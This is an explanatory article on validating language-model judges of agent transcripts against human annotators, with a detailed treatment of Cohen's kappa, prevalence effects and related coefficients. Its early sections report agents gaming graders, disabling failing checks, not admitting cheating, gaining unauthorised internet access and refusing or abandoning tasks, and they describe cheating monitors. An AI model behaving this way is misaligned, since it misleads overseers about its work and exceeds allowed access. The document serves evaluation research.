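# Language models as judges of behavioural transcripts: checking their labels against human annotators, and what a Cohen's kappa near 0.40 means

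## How language models label transcripts and how people check the labels

Researchers who test AI systems often want to know how a system behaved as well as whether it succeeded, so they study transcripts, which are records of what the system said, reasoned and did in one conversation or task. There are usually far too many for people to read, so a second language model, the judge, reads them and assigns labels such as "refused" or "deceived the user". It follows a codebook, a set of written definitions and examples that a judge or a person uses to decide when a label applies. People then label a small sample of the same transcripts, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels to decide how far to trust the judge on the rest. Transcripts are also called "logs" or "trajectories", judges are sometimes called "scanners" or "monitors", and many papers call the codebook a "rubric".

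### Why researchers read transcripts, and why they cannot read them all

Many of these transcripts come from agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task. An agent's transcript usually contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and what the tools return, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Some transcripts also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working.

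Most tests of agents report a pass rate, the share of attempts that reached the right final result. But an agent can pass without doing the task as intended. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked agents to take down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader recorded a success. In another test, CAISI found that o4-mini had disabled a failed check in a program instead of fixing the problem.

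Failures are just as hard to interpret. AISI ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, while another set off the model provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts these attempts as failures, just like attempts in which the agent lacked the skill. Some differences cannot show up in the outcome at all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent which considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. Telling the two apart requires process evidence, which is evidence from the steps in a transcript about how an outcome came about.

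Asking the agent what it did can't replace reading the transcript. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that had tried to break the rules of a test did not reliably admit it, and they described the action as wrong less than half the time.

A person or a model has to read the transcripts. AISI's hacking exercises alone produced 6,390 of them, many as long as a novel. One person spending an hour on each would need about three working years. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find four evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The findings from that investigation were also about process. Anthropic reported, for instance, that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that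 it was operating on the real internet.

Keyword search can also label transcripts, and it takes less compute than a language model. Meridian Labs' *Examples*, part of the documentation for a transcript-analysis tool, includes a search for refusals that looks for phrases such as "I can't" and "too dangerous", with a warning that it will produce more false alarms than a language model would. For example, the search would flag an agent that writes "I can't find the file", even though the agent has not refused anything.

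### From a question to a set of labels

AISI built that tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* summarises a longer paper on how to use it. The longer paper follows one example, a judge that looks for refusals, from start to finish.

Labelling transcripts starts with a question, and the first version is usually too broad. For example, "Why did the agent fail?" has no yes-or-no answer that two readers could compare. The researchers who asked this question read some transcripts by hand, noticed that models given hacking exercises often refused, and narrowed the question to refusals. Kirgis and colleagues describe this step as a funnel, in which the evaluator reads examples, finds the cases that could confuse a reader, and turns the general question into necessary and sufficient conditions for the label.

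Those conditions become the codebook. The refusal codebook had four categories. "No refusal" meant that the agent earnestly tried to solve the task. "Partial refusal" meant that it showed some refusal but still made meaningful progress. "Indirect refusal" meant that it avoided the task without openly declining it, and "critical refusal" meant that it refused persistently and never made an attempt. The judge also answered yes or no to whether any refusal had occurred. Messier behaviour needs a more detailed codebook. For its search for cheating, CAISI wrote categories for the known risks of each test, added examples of what to include and exclude, and kept an "other" category for unforeseen cases.

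A judge can label a message, a step or a whole transcript. The refusal judge read whole transcripts because a model can refuse at first and comply later, and a judge that stopped at the first refusal would mislabel such a case. AISI's cheating monitor labels both individual actions and whole transcripts. The unit determines what a rate means. AISI found that one agent refused in 10% of attempts, which is a rate per transcript. It also found that several agents wrote something like "this task can't be solved" in about 30% of their messages, but a rate per message can't be used to work out how many attempts ended in giving up.

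The codebook then goes into the judge prompt along with the transcript. The prompt has to mark where the transcript begins and ends, because in early runs the refusal judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it. The prompt may also need facts that the transcript lacks. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a prompt that includes the agent's score and information about the intended solution. A reader without these could hardly tell a shortcut from a legitimate answer. CAISI had three models read each transcript, and each returned its labels with a justification, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averaged the confidences and counted a detection when the average reached 5. A higher threshold would have given fewer detections from the same transcripts.

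Once the prompt is settled, the judge labels the full set of transcripts. The share that gets a given label is the judge rate, which is the number that usually appears in a paper's results.

### The human check

To test the judge, researchers have people label a sample of the transcripts, called the human subset. They then compare the judge's label for each of these transcripts with a reference label, which is either one human label or a combination of several. Many papers call the reference label "ground truth", which means only that the analysis treats it as correct.

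The amount of human labelling needed to check a judge depends on the behaviour. AISI advises that one careful annotator can settle an objective question, such as whether an agent produced valid code, but a subjective one, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used two experts. The first labelled 320 responses using the same codebook that went into the judge prompt. The second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Because the codebook was shared, disagreements at least concern the same definitions, and comparing the two experts' labels shows how closely people agree when they apply them.

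The researchers considered refusal relatively objective, so one of them labelled the samples used to check the refusal judge. They found it hard to determine how many samples to label and settled on 400, a quarter of the dataset. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 on the yes-or-no question of whether a response was a refusal. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a judge misses refusals and when it labels other responses as refusals. Across all four categories, 99.0% of the judge's labels matched the researcher's. The paper names GPT-5 as the model it validated but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4 in the next sentence, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

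Despite those high scores, the check showed that the codebook did not cover agents that abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the software environment. The researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include abandoning a task on the claim that it cannot be solved, then reran the judge and compared it with their validation set again. They report that the new wording helped with edge cases, especially agents that seemed to engage with the task but were working on something else.

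The 0.998 and the 99.0% appear to belong to the old definition, because the paper gives them before it describes the change. Under the new definition, a transcript can move from "no refusal" to "indirect refusal" even though the agent's behaviour is the same. The second comparison is a weaker test than the first, because the researchers had already used those transcripts to improve the codebook. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that played no part in refining it. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, part of the software's documentation, describes a validation set as a "rough heuristic" for seeing how changes to a prompt affect the results.

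### The two-by-two table

For any yes-or-no label, a table with four cells can show how the judge's answers compare with the human's. Kirgis and colleagues published the counts for one such table from their check of a test that simulates an airline's customer service desk. They wanted to know which of its 50 tasks were flawed, for instance because the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy. GPT-5 judged the tasks by reading transcripts of failed attempts, and the researchers checked every task by hand. These labels apply to tasks rather than transcripts, but the arithmetic is the same.

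| | Human: flawed | Human: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flawed | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Judge: sound | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Five quantities come out of this table, if one takes the human labels as correct:

- Prevalence is the share of cases in which the behaviour, here a flaw, really occurs: 25 of 50, or 50%.
- The judge rate is the share that the judge labels positive: 35 of 50, or 70%.
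- Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the judge catches: 23 of 25, or 92%.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the judge leaves unlabelled: 13 of 25, or 52%.
- Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that are right: 23 of 35, or 66%.

GPT-5 missed almost nothing but raised many false alarms. A paper that reported only the judge's rate would have overstated the problem by 20 percentage points. Overall, the judge agreed with the researchers on 36 tasks, or 72%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, was 0.44. F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, gives a more favourable score of 0.77. The researchers checked manually after the judges had produced a first set of flags, so the judges' labels may have influenced theirs, and the true agreement could be lower.

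The judge rate differs from the prevalence whenever the judge makes unequal numbers of false positives and false negatives. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a human annotator found planning in 11 of 56 agent steps, and the judge found it in 22. The two rates can also be equal when many labels are wrong. If GPT-5 had wrongly cleared 12 flawed tasks as well as wrongly flagging 12 sound ones, its rate would have matched the researchers' 50%, but 24 of its 50 labels would have been wrong.

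Many human checks cover only transcripts that the judge flagged. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs agents on many tests, researchers examined a sample of these transcripts. This gives the judge's precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody looked for the behaviour in the transcripts it hadn't flagged. Similarly, people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, and CAISI warned that it might have missed others.

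AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI asks readers to treat the cheating rates the monitor produces as lower bounds. This is reasonable if false alarms are now rare, but a judge with the specificity of GPT-5 in the table above would give a rate well above the true one.

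### What "calibration" means

Papers in this literature use "calibration" in largely unrelated senses. The researchers behind the refusal judge use it to describe rewriting the definition of indirect refusal. In this sense, to calibrate is to tune a codebook or prompt until the judge and the human annotators agree.

Statisticians use "calibration" to mean measuring the judge's errors without changing the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines a calibration set as a collection of cases labelled by both humans and the judge, used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers can then use those estimates to correct the rate at which the judge assigns a label in the remaining cases. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimates can be applied to transcripts from a different AI system only on the assumption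 that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across systems. Some methods avoid that assumption but require new human labels for each system.

In machine learning more broadly, a judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preference labels to adjust a judge's stated confidence. A well-calibrated judge can still be a poor detector, for example if it reports 60% confidence in every label and is right 60% of the time. From here on, calibrating a codebook means tuning it towards agreement, and a calibration set is a set of human labels used to estimate a judge's error rates.

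## What Cohen's kappa measures and what a value of 0.40 says

Two raters can agree often even if neither pays attention to the content. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of transcripts and a judge answers "no" every time. The judge will agree with an accurate human annotator on 95% of transcripts without ever detecting the behaviour. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, gives a less extreme example in which two raters agree on 68% of subjects, no more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is meant to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

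### The formula

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of transcripts to which both raters give the same label. Chance agreement is the share on which they would match if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own rates of "yes" and "no". For yes-or-no labels, this is the product of the raters' "yes" rates plus the product of their "no" rates.

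In the airline check from the previous section, the researchers labelled 50% of the tasks as flawed and GPT-5 labelled 70%. If the two sets of labels were independent, both would be "flawed" for 0.50 × 0.70 = 35% of tasks and both would be "sound" for 0.50 × 0.30 = 15%, so chance agreement is 50%. GPT-5 and the researchers agreed on 72% of tasks, which is 22 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 22/50, or 0.44.

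Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. It also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement, which is probably the easiest form to interpret. At a kappa of 0.40, the judge and the human disagree 60% as often as they would by chance. Krippendorff (2011) uses the same form in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* to define alpha, a related coefficient that also works for more than two raters.

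Chance agreement is a baseline for comparison. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), a widely used guide for medical researchers, points out that the calculation corresponds to raters who guess independently on every item, at rates close to their observed label frequencies. Real raters don't behave like this, so a chance agreement of 50% in the airline check doesn't mean that GPT-5 guessed on half of the tasks.

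### What Cohen designed it for

The psychologist and statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure chance-corrected agreement between two raters on a nominal scale, a set of categories with no order, such as diagnoses (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999, *Beyond kappa*). Cohen had in mind two raters of equal standing, and McHugh quotes his remark that there is typically "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

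Researchers who check a judge usually want to know instead how often it departs from the reference label, and in which direction. Krippendorff separates these two aims in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program. Labels are replicable if different people working independently from the same written instructions produce the same ones, and accurate if they match a trusted standard. Krippendorff considers accuracy the stronger evidence but adds that trusted standards are rarely available.

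Kappa is symmetrical, meaning that swapping the two raters doesn't change its value. This makes it suitable for measuring replicability but is a drawback for measuring accuracy, because a judge that flags twice as many transcripts as the human can have the same kappa as one that flags half as many.

### Why 0.40 does not mean that 40% of the labels are right

Kappa is not the percentage of labels that are correct, though published guides encourage that reading. McHugh writes that a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 means that 40% to 50% of the data are erroneous. She also suggests squaring kappa to estimate the share of accurate data. By that method, only 16% of the labels from a judge with a kappa of 0.40 would be accurate. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a statistical commentary on a kidney disease study, repeats her argument and treats a kappa of 0.61 as a 61% agreement rate.

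An example in McHugh's article contradicts this reading. In a laboratory study, people and a machine agreed on 94.2% of samples when identifying abnormal ones, but the kappa was 0.555. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%, presumably because most samples were normal. They give no reason to think that nearly half of the data were wrong. McHugh concludes that a laboratory director could not tell from the kappa whether there was a problem.

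Two raters with yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.40 must agree on at least two thirds of cases. They reach this minimum if, for example, the judge and the human annotator agree on "yes" for 30 of 90 transcripts and on "no" for another 30, and the judge alone labels the remaining 30 "yes". Agreement has no similar upper limit short of 100%, and it can exceed 99% with a kappa of 0.40 when nearly all transcripts lack the behaviour.

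*Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* misreads a kappa of 0.5 as agreement "50 % better than chance alone". This is true only if chance agreement is 50%, because agreement is then 75%, which is one and a half times as high. If chance agreement is 82%, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to 91% agreement, which is only 11% better than chance.

### Three judges with the same kappa

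The three judges below are invented, and each has a kappa of exactly 0.40. "Human only" means the human found the behaviour and the judge did not, and "judge only" means the reverse.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts checked | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both yes | 35 | 46 | 168 |
| Human only | 15 | 54 | 32 |
| Judge only | 15 | 54 | 232 |
| Both no | 35 | 846 | 568 |
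| Human rate | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Judge rate | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 89.2% | 73.6% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% | 56% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 46% | 84% |
| Specificity | 70% | 94% | 71% |
| Precision | 70% | 46% | 42% |

Judge A is the simplest case: the behaviour occurs in half of the transcripts, and the judge is right 70% of the time whether or not the behaviour is present.

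Judge B agrees with the human far more often than judge A does, but mostly on transcripts without the behaviour. It misses 54 of the 100 transcripts with the behaviour, and 54 of the 100 it flags are false alarms. These errors cancel, so its rate of 10% exactly matches the human rate. A paper could report that rate correctly, but if it quoted flagged transcripts as examples of the behaviour, it would be wrong more than half the time.

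Judge C finds 168 of the 200 cases the human found, but adds 232 false alarms. It therefore reports the behaviour in 40% of transcripts, compared with 20% for the human. If the labels were for deception, a reader of the judge's results would think the AI system deceived its users twice as often as the human labels show.

Kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge reports a behaviour too often or too rarely. Swapping the human and the judge in C's table would give a fourth judge with the same kappa, but this one would report the behaviour 20% of the time, against 40% for the human, with a sensitivity of 42% and a precision of 84%.

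The difference in rates also limits how high kappa can go. Judge C flags 400 transcripts and the human flags 200, so they must disagree on at least 200. Even if judge C caught every case the human found, its kappa would be only 0.55. Researchers who saw a kappa of 0.40 and rewrote the codebook to help judge C find more cases would gain little, because its main fault is flagging too many transcripts.

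A reader can recover the whole table from kappa if a paper also gives the human rate and the judge rate in the human subset. The two rates determine chance agreement, and observed agreement is chance agreement plus kappa times (1 − chance agreement). The share of transcripts that both raters label "yes" is then (observed agreement + human rate + judge rate − 1) / 2. For judge C this is (0.736 + 0.20 + 0.40 − 1) / 2 = 0.168, or 168 transcripts in 1,000, and the other cells follow by subtraction. A reader can't use the judge rate from the full dataset, because the human subset may have a different mix of cases.

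### Where the verbal scales come from

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word. The most common scale comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". A kappa of 0.40 is at the top of the "fair" range.

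Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries. They wanted consistent names for ranges of kappa, and they called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the same patient records and sorted the patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

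That example includes two kappas close to 0.40. Landis and Koch merged "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful", which in effect turns the diagnosis into a yes-or-no label. The two neurologists then agreed on 74% of the Winnipeg patients, with a kappa of 0.41, and on 68% of the New Orleans patients, with a kappa of 0.39. On the scale, the first kappa is "moderate" and the second "fair", though Landis and Koch found no significant difference between them. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed the disease in 81% of the Winnipeg patients and the other neurologist in 61%, so the disagreement was lopsided, as it is for judge C. Landis and Koch concluded that the diagnostic criteria were "not very distinct" as these two neurologists applied them, and did not treat values near 0.40 as a reason to use the diagnoses.

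Later papers often used the labels without the reservations. McHugh and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* both attribute the scale to Cohen, which gives it an authority that Landis and Koch never claimed. The boundaries have also shifted, so a kappa of 0.40 is "fair" in one paper and "moderate" in another. *Intra and interobserver reliability of the interpretation of high-resolution computed tomography*, a study of lung scans of premature infants, uses a version in which "moderate" runs from 0.40 to 0.59.

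The statistician Joseph Fleiss used broader bands in a 1981 textbook: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good, and above 0.75 is excellent. These were a rule of thumb. Neither Fleiss nor Landis and Koch derived their bands from the consequences of labelling errors.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are much stricter. His textbook *Content Analysis* recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. He is concerned with whether other people could reproduce the data and how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, so he would require a higher alpha when the potential harm is greater. This is a better reason for a cut-off than wanting consistent vocabulary, though it doesn't justify 0.667 or 0.800 specifically. Alpha differs slightly from kappa because it pools the two raters' label frequencies. It is about 0.40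 for judges A and B and about 0.37 for judge C, so all three are well below the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

McHugh also wanted a stricter standard and considered any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, which uses both her scale and Landis and Koch's, gives her term for 0.40 to 0.59 as "weak". She argued that errors in clinical laboratories can harm patients, which is a reasonable concern, and that many textbooks ask for at least 80% agreement. She also objected to calling 0.61 "substantial" because almost 40% of the data would be faulty. That objection confuses kappa with percentage agreement, so it isn't a good reason to require 0.60 in a laboratory, though there may be others.

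Another approach is to compare a kappa with others from the same field. *Benchmarking Kappa* did this for assessments of how organisations develop software, dividing the kappas observed across 70 assessed processes into quartiles. Such a benchmark has an empirical basis that the verbal scales lack, but it can't show whether the labels are good enough, because even a kappa in the top quartile may be too low if agreement is poor across the field.

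### "Kappa is moderate, so the labels are usable"

Papers rarely state this argument, but they rely on it implicitly whenever they report a "moderate" kappa in the method section and then use the judge's labels without correction in the results. The argument depends on several premises, most of which are doubtful when kappa is 0.40.

Whether a kappa of 0.40 counts as "moderate" depends on which version of the scale the researchers chose, and possibly on a single label. If judge A had caught one more of the cases it missed, its kappa would have been 0.42 and its rating would have changed from "fair" to "moderate". With only 100 transcripts, a difference of one label is well within sampling error.

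The argument also wrongly assumes that judges with the same kappa are about equally good. Judges A, B and C are counterexamples. The problem is worse when the behaviours differ in prevalence, because the same sensitivity and specificity give a lower kappa for a rare behaviour.

Kappa measures how well the judge agrees with a human annotator, whose labels may themselves be wrong, since people misread transcripts and disagree with each other about them. A kappa of 0.40 may understate how good the judge is if the human labels are unreliable, or overstate it if the judge and the annotator make the same mistakes.

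The most important premise is that the remaining errors are acceptable for the purpose at hand, and kappa alone cannot establish this. Suppose researchers want to find cases of deception for people to read. With judge C, they could read 400 transcripts instead of 1,000 and still find 84% of the cases. This seems worthwhile, as long as a person reads each flagged transcript before anyone reports it. But if they wanted to publish the rate of deception, judge C's labels would give twice the true rate. Judge B, which has the same kappa, would be a poor search tool because it misses more than half of the cases, but its rate happens to be right.

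A significance test doesn't help much in interpreting a kappa of 0.40. *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients* distinguishes between using kappa to test whether raters agree more than chance would predict and using it to measure how much they agree. With a reasonably large sample, a kappa of 0.40 will easily pass the test for better-than-chance agreement. Passing rules out a judge whose labels are unrelated to the human's, which is a very weak requirement for a measuring instrument.

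There is still a case for keeping a common scale. Kilem Gwet, who wrote a handbook on agreement between raters, argues that long-time users of kappa have found Landis and Koch's benchmarks useful. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* concedes that the categories are arbitrary but uses them because orthopaedic researchers recognise them. With a shared scale, even an arbitrary one, readers know roughly where a result stands, and researchers can't pick a flattering adjective after seeing the number. Without the scale, papers would probably describe their kappas as "good" or "encouraging", which would be worse.

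This is a good argument for using the same words for the same numbers. It is weaker now that several scales are in use, because researchers with a kappa of 0.40 can again choose between "fair", "moderate" and "weak". It also doesn't justify treating "moderate" agreement as usable. Gwet also writes in the AgreeStat handbook that quality standards are to be expected to vary between fields, which is hard to reconcile with one threshold for every use. The convention probably does little harm if researchers name the scale and print the four counts beside the word, so that readers can see whether the judge resembles A, B or C.

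### How 0.40 compares with published values

A kappa of 0.40 looks low next to the published values for language-model judges in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies in which language models graded medical text and other outputs, and plots Cohen's kappa for ten of them. The values range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78 and a mean of 0.76. Even the lowest is above GPT-5's 0.44 in the airline check.

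Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The highest value, 0.88, was for GPT-4o assessing the quality of medical images. A judge that graded clinical risk in four classes reached 0.67, and the lowest value, 0.59, was for a judge of educational dialogues and personalised discharge summaries. Li and colleagues observe that judges tend to do better on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics than on open-ended or subjective ones. Deciding whether an agent deceived someone over a long transcript is closer to an open-ended or subjective task. The ten studies also differ in how many categories they use and how often each occurs, and both affect kappa, so a difference of 0.38 from the median can't be converted into a difference in accuracy.

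Selective reporting probably also raises the median. Only ten of the 134 studies contribute a kappa. The other 124 didn't necessarily hide bad results, since many used other measures, such as percentage agreement or correlation. But researchers with a disappointing kappa have an obvious reason to report something else. Percentage agreement can sound better than kappa for the same data, as in one of the ten studies, which reports both 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

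Selection can also happen within a study. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had perturbed the concepts. Li and colleagues mention both values in the text, but the range they give for the ten studies does not include 0.24. Adding it as an eleventh value would lower the mean from 0.76 to about 0.71. The choice of reference label can matter even more. In another study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

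Tuning the judge prompt can also raise a published kappa if researchers compute it on the same transcripts they used for tuning. Similarly, Krippendorff warns that letting human coders discuss the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus produces "deceptively higher" agreement.

We can't tell from the review how far all this raises the median, but relatively few missing results could lower it. If ten of the other 124 studies had unreported kappas below 0.59, the median of the resulting twenty values would also be below 0.59. A few very poor results would affect the mean even more. So 0.40 is clearly low among the kappas that medical researchers have chosen to publish, but its rank among the kappas for all the judges they have tried is much less certain.

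## Why kappa falls when a behaviour is rare

Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa if nearly all the cases are of one kind. The medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this a paradox in 1990. *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*, a set of statistics notes, reproduces two tables they used to illustrate it.

| | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
|---|---|---|
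| Both yes | 40 | 80 |
| Only rater 1 yes | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 yes | 6 | 5 |
| Both no | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |

In the lopsided sample, one rater says "yes" to 90% of cases and the other to 85%. Random labels at those rates would match 78% of the time, so the raters could beat chance by at most 22 percentage points, and they beat it by 7. In the balanced sample, they beat it by 35 points out of a possible 50.

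Kappa can be far lower than observed agreement when one label is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reworks a study in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. Changing the agreed ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77, while observed agreement stayed at 88%.

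This shows how strongly kappa depends on the mix of cases, but the mix isn't the only thing that changed. The examiners agreed on a "no" once in the real data and 26 times in the altered data, so the altered data contain much better evidence that the examiners can tell the two kinds of eye apart.

### One judge at three levels of prevalence

A cleaner test holds the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the prevalence. Judge C from the previous section has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 71%. The table shows how its kappa changes as the behaviour becomes rarer, assuming the human labels are correct.

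| Prevalence | 50% | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rate | 56.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
| Both yes | 42.0% | 16.8% | 4.2% |
| Both no | 35.5% | 56.8% | 67.5% |
| Observed agreement | 77.5% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| Chance agreement | 50.0% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Precision | 74% | 42% | 13% |

At 5% prevalence, the judge flags 84% of the transcripts with the behaviour, which is 4.2% of all transcripts. It also flags 29% of those without it, which is another 27.55%, so it flags 31.75% in total. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.3175 + 0.95 × 0.6825, or 66.4%. Observed agreement is 71.7%, about 5.2 percentage points above chance out of a possible 33.6, so kappa is 0.16.

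Observed agreement hardly changes across the table. The agreement above chance shrinks because it follows a simple rule:

agreement above chance = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last factor describes the judge and stays at 0.55. The rest, 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence), is the probability that, of two transcripts picked at random, one has the behaviour and the other doesn't. It falls from 0.50 to 0.095 as prevalence drops from 50% to 5%. A judge's skill shows only in how well its labels separate transcripts with the behaviour from those without, and a sample where nearly all the transcripts are alike has few such differences to detect.

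Kappa also falls when nearly every transcript has the behaviour. At 95% prevalence, this judge's kappa would be 0.24. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for pairs of evaluators with equal sensitivity and specificity, and the paradox of low kappa despite high agreement becomes visible once prevalence passes 60%.

A kappa measured on one mix of transcripts doesn't apply to another. If researchers built a human-labelled subset in which half the transcripts contain the behaviour, they would find a kappa of 0.55 for this judge. If they then ran the judge on a full dataset in which 5% of transcripts contain the behaviour, 87% of the transcripts it flagged would be false alarms.

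### Prevalence and bias

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, which concerns raters who use a label at different rates. Statisticians call this difference "bias", whichever rater is right. In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated its effect on kappa from the effect of prevalence, using two indexes that *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* sets out:

- The prevalence index is the share of cases on which both raters say "yes" minus the share on which both say "no".
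- The bias index is the difference between the two raters' "yes" rates.

Kappa then depends on these two indexes and the observed agreement:

kappa = (2 × observed agreement − 1 + bias² − prevalence index²) / (1 + bias² − prevalence index²)

For judge C at 20% prevalence, the prevalence index is 0.168 − 0.568 = −0.40 and the bias index is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Observed agreement is 73.6%, so kappa is (0.472 + 0.04 − 0.16) / (1 + 0.04 − 0.16), which is 0.40 as before.

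In the formula, a lopsided mix of labels lowers kappa and bias raises it. Judge C makes 264 errors in 1,000 transcripts, 232 false alarms and 32 misses. If the same number of errors were split evenly between the two types, with the agreed labels unchanged, the bias would disappear and kappa would fall to 0.37. The uneven split therefore makes Judge C's kappa slightly higher, even though it distorts the reported rate. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, when observed agreement is held fixed, raters with similar label rates get a lower kappa than raters with different ones. This happens because raters with different rates would match less often by chance, so the same observed agreement is further above the chance baseline.

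Judge C's high judge rate still caps its kappa at 0.55, because two raters who label the behaviour present at different rates must disagree on some transcripts. But for a given number of disagreements, kappa is higher if most of them go in one direction.

The two indexes don't fully separate the effects of the data from those of the raters, though. The prevalence index equals the sum of the two "yes" rates minus 1, so it rises when a judge flags more of the same transcripts. If judge C had flagged 20% of transcripts, as the human did, the index would have been −0.60 rather than −0.40.

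### PABAK, AC1 and alpha

Several coefficients estimate chance agreement differently from kappa. The choice of coefficient can matter a lot, as it does for Judge B, which had a kappa of 0.40 at 10% prevalence.

The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is the kappa the raters would have had if the two kinds of agreement were equally common and the two kinds of disagreement were also equally common. Chance agreement is then 50% for a yes-or-no label, and the formula reduces to 2 × observed agreement − 1. Judge B agrees with the human on 89.2% of transcripts, so its PABAK is 0.78. The calculation in effect replaces the 46 transcripts that both raters labelled "yes" and the 846 that both labelled "no" with 446 of each. PABAK equals the S coefficient that Bennett and colleagues proposed in 1954. With more than two categories, chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories.

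*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance agreement for yes-or-no labels is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' "yes" rates. This formula is based on the assumption that raters guess only on hard cases, and that hard cases are most common when the labels are evenly split. For judge B, q is 0.10 and chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.892 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.87.

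Krippendorff's alpha, introduced in the previous section, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random, without replacement, from both raters' pooled labels. In a large sample with yes-or-no labels, this expected disagreement is almost exactly 2 × q × (1 − q), which Gwet's AC1 instead uses as the agreement expected by chance. For judge B this quantity is 18% and the observed disagreement is 10.8%, so alpha is only 1 − 10.8/18 = 0.40.

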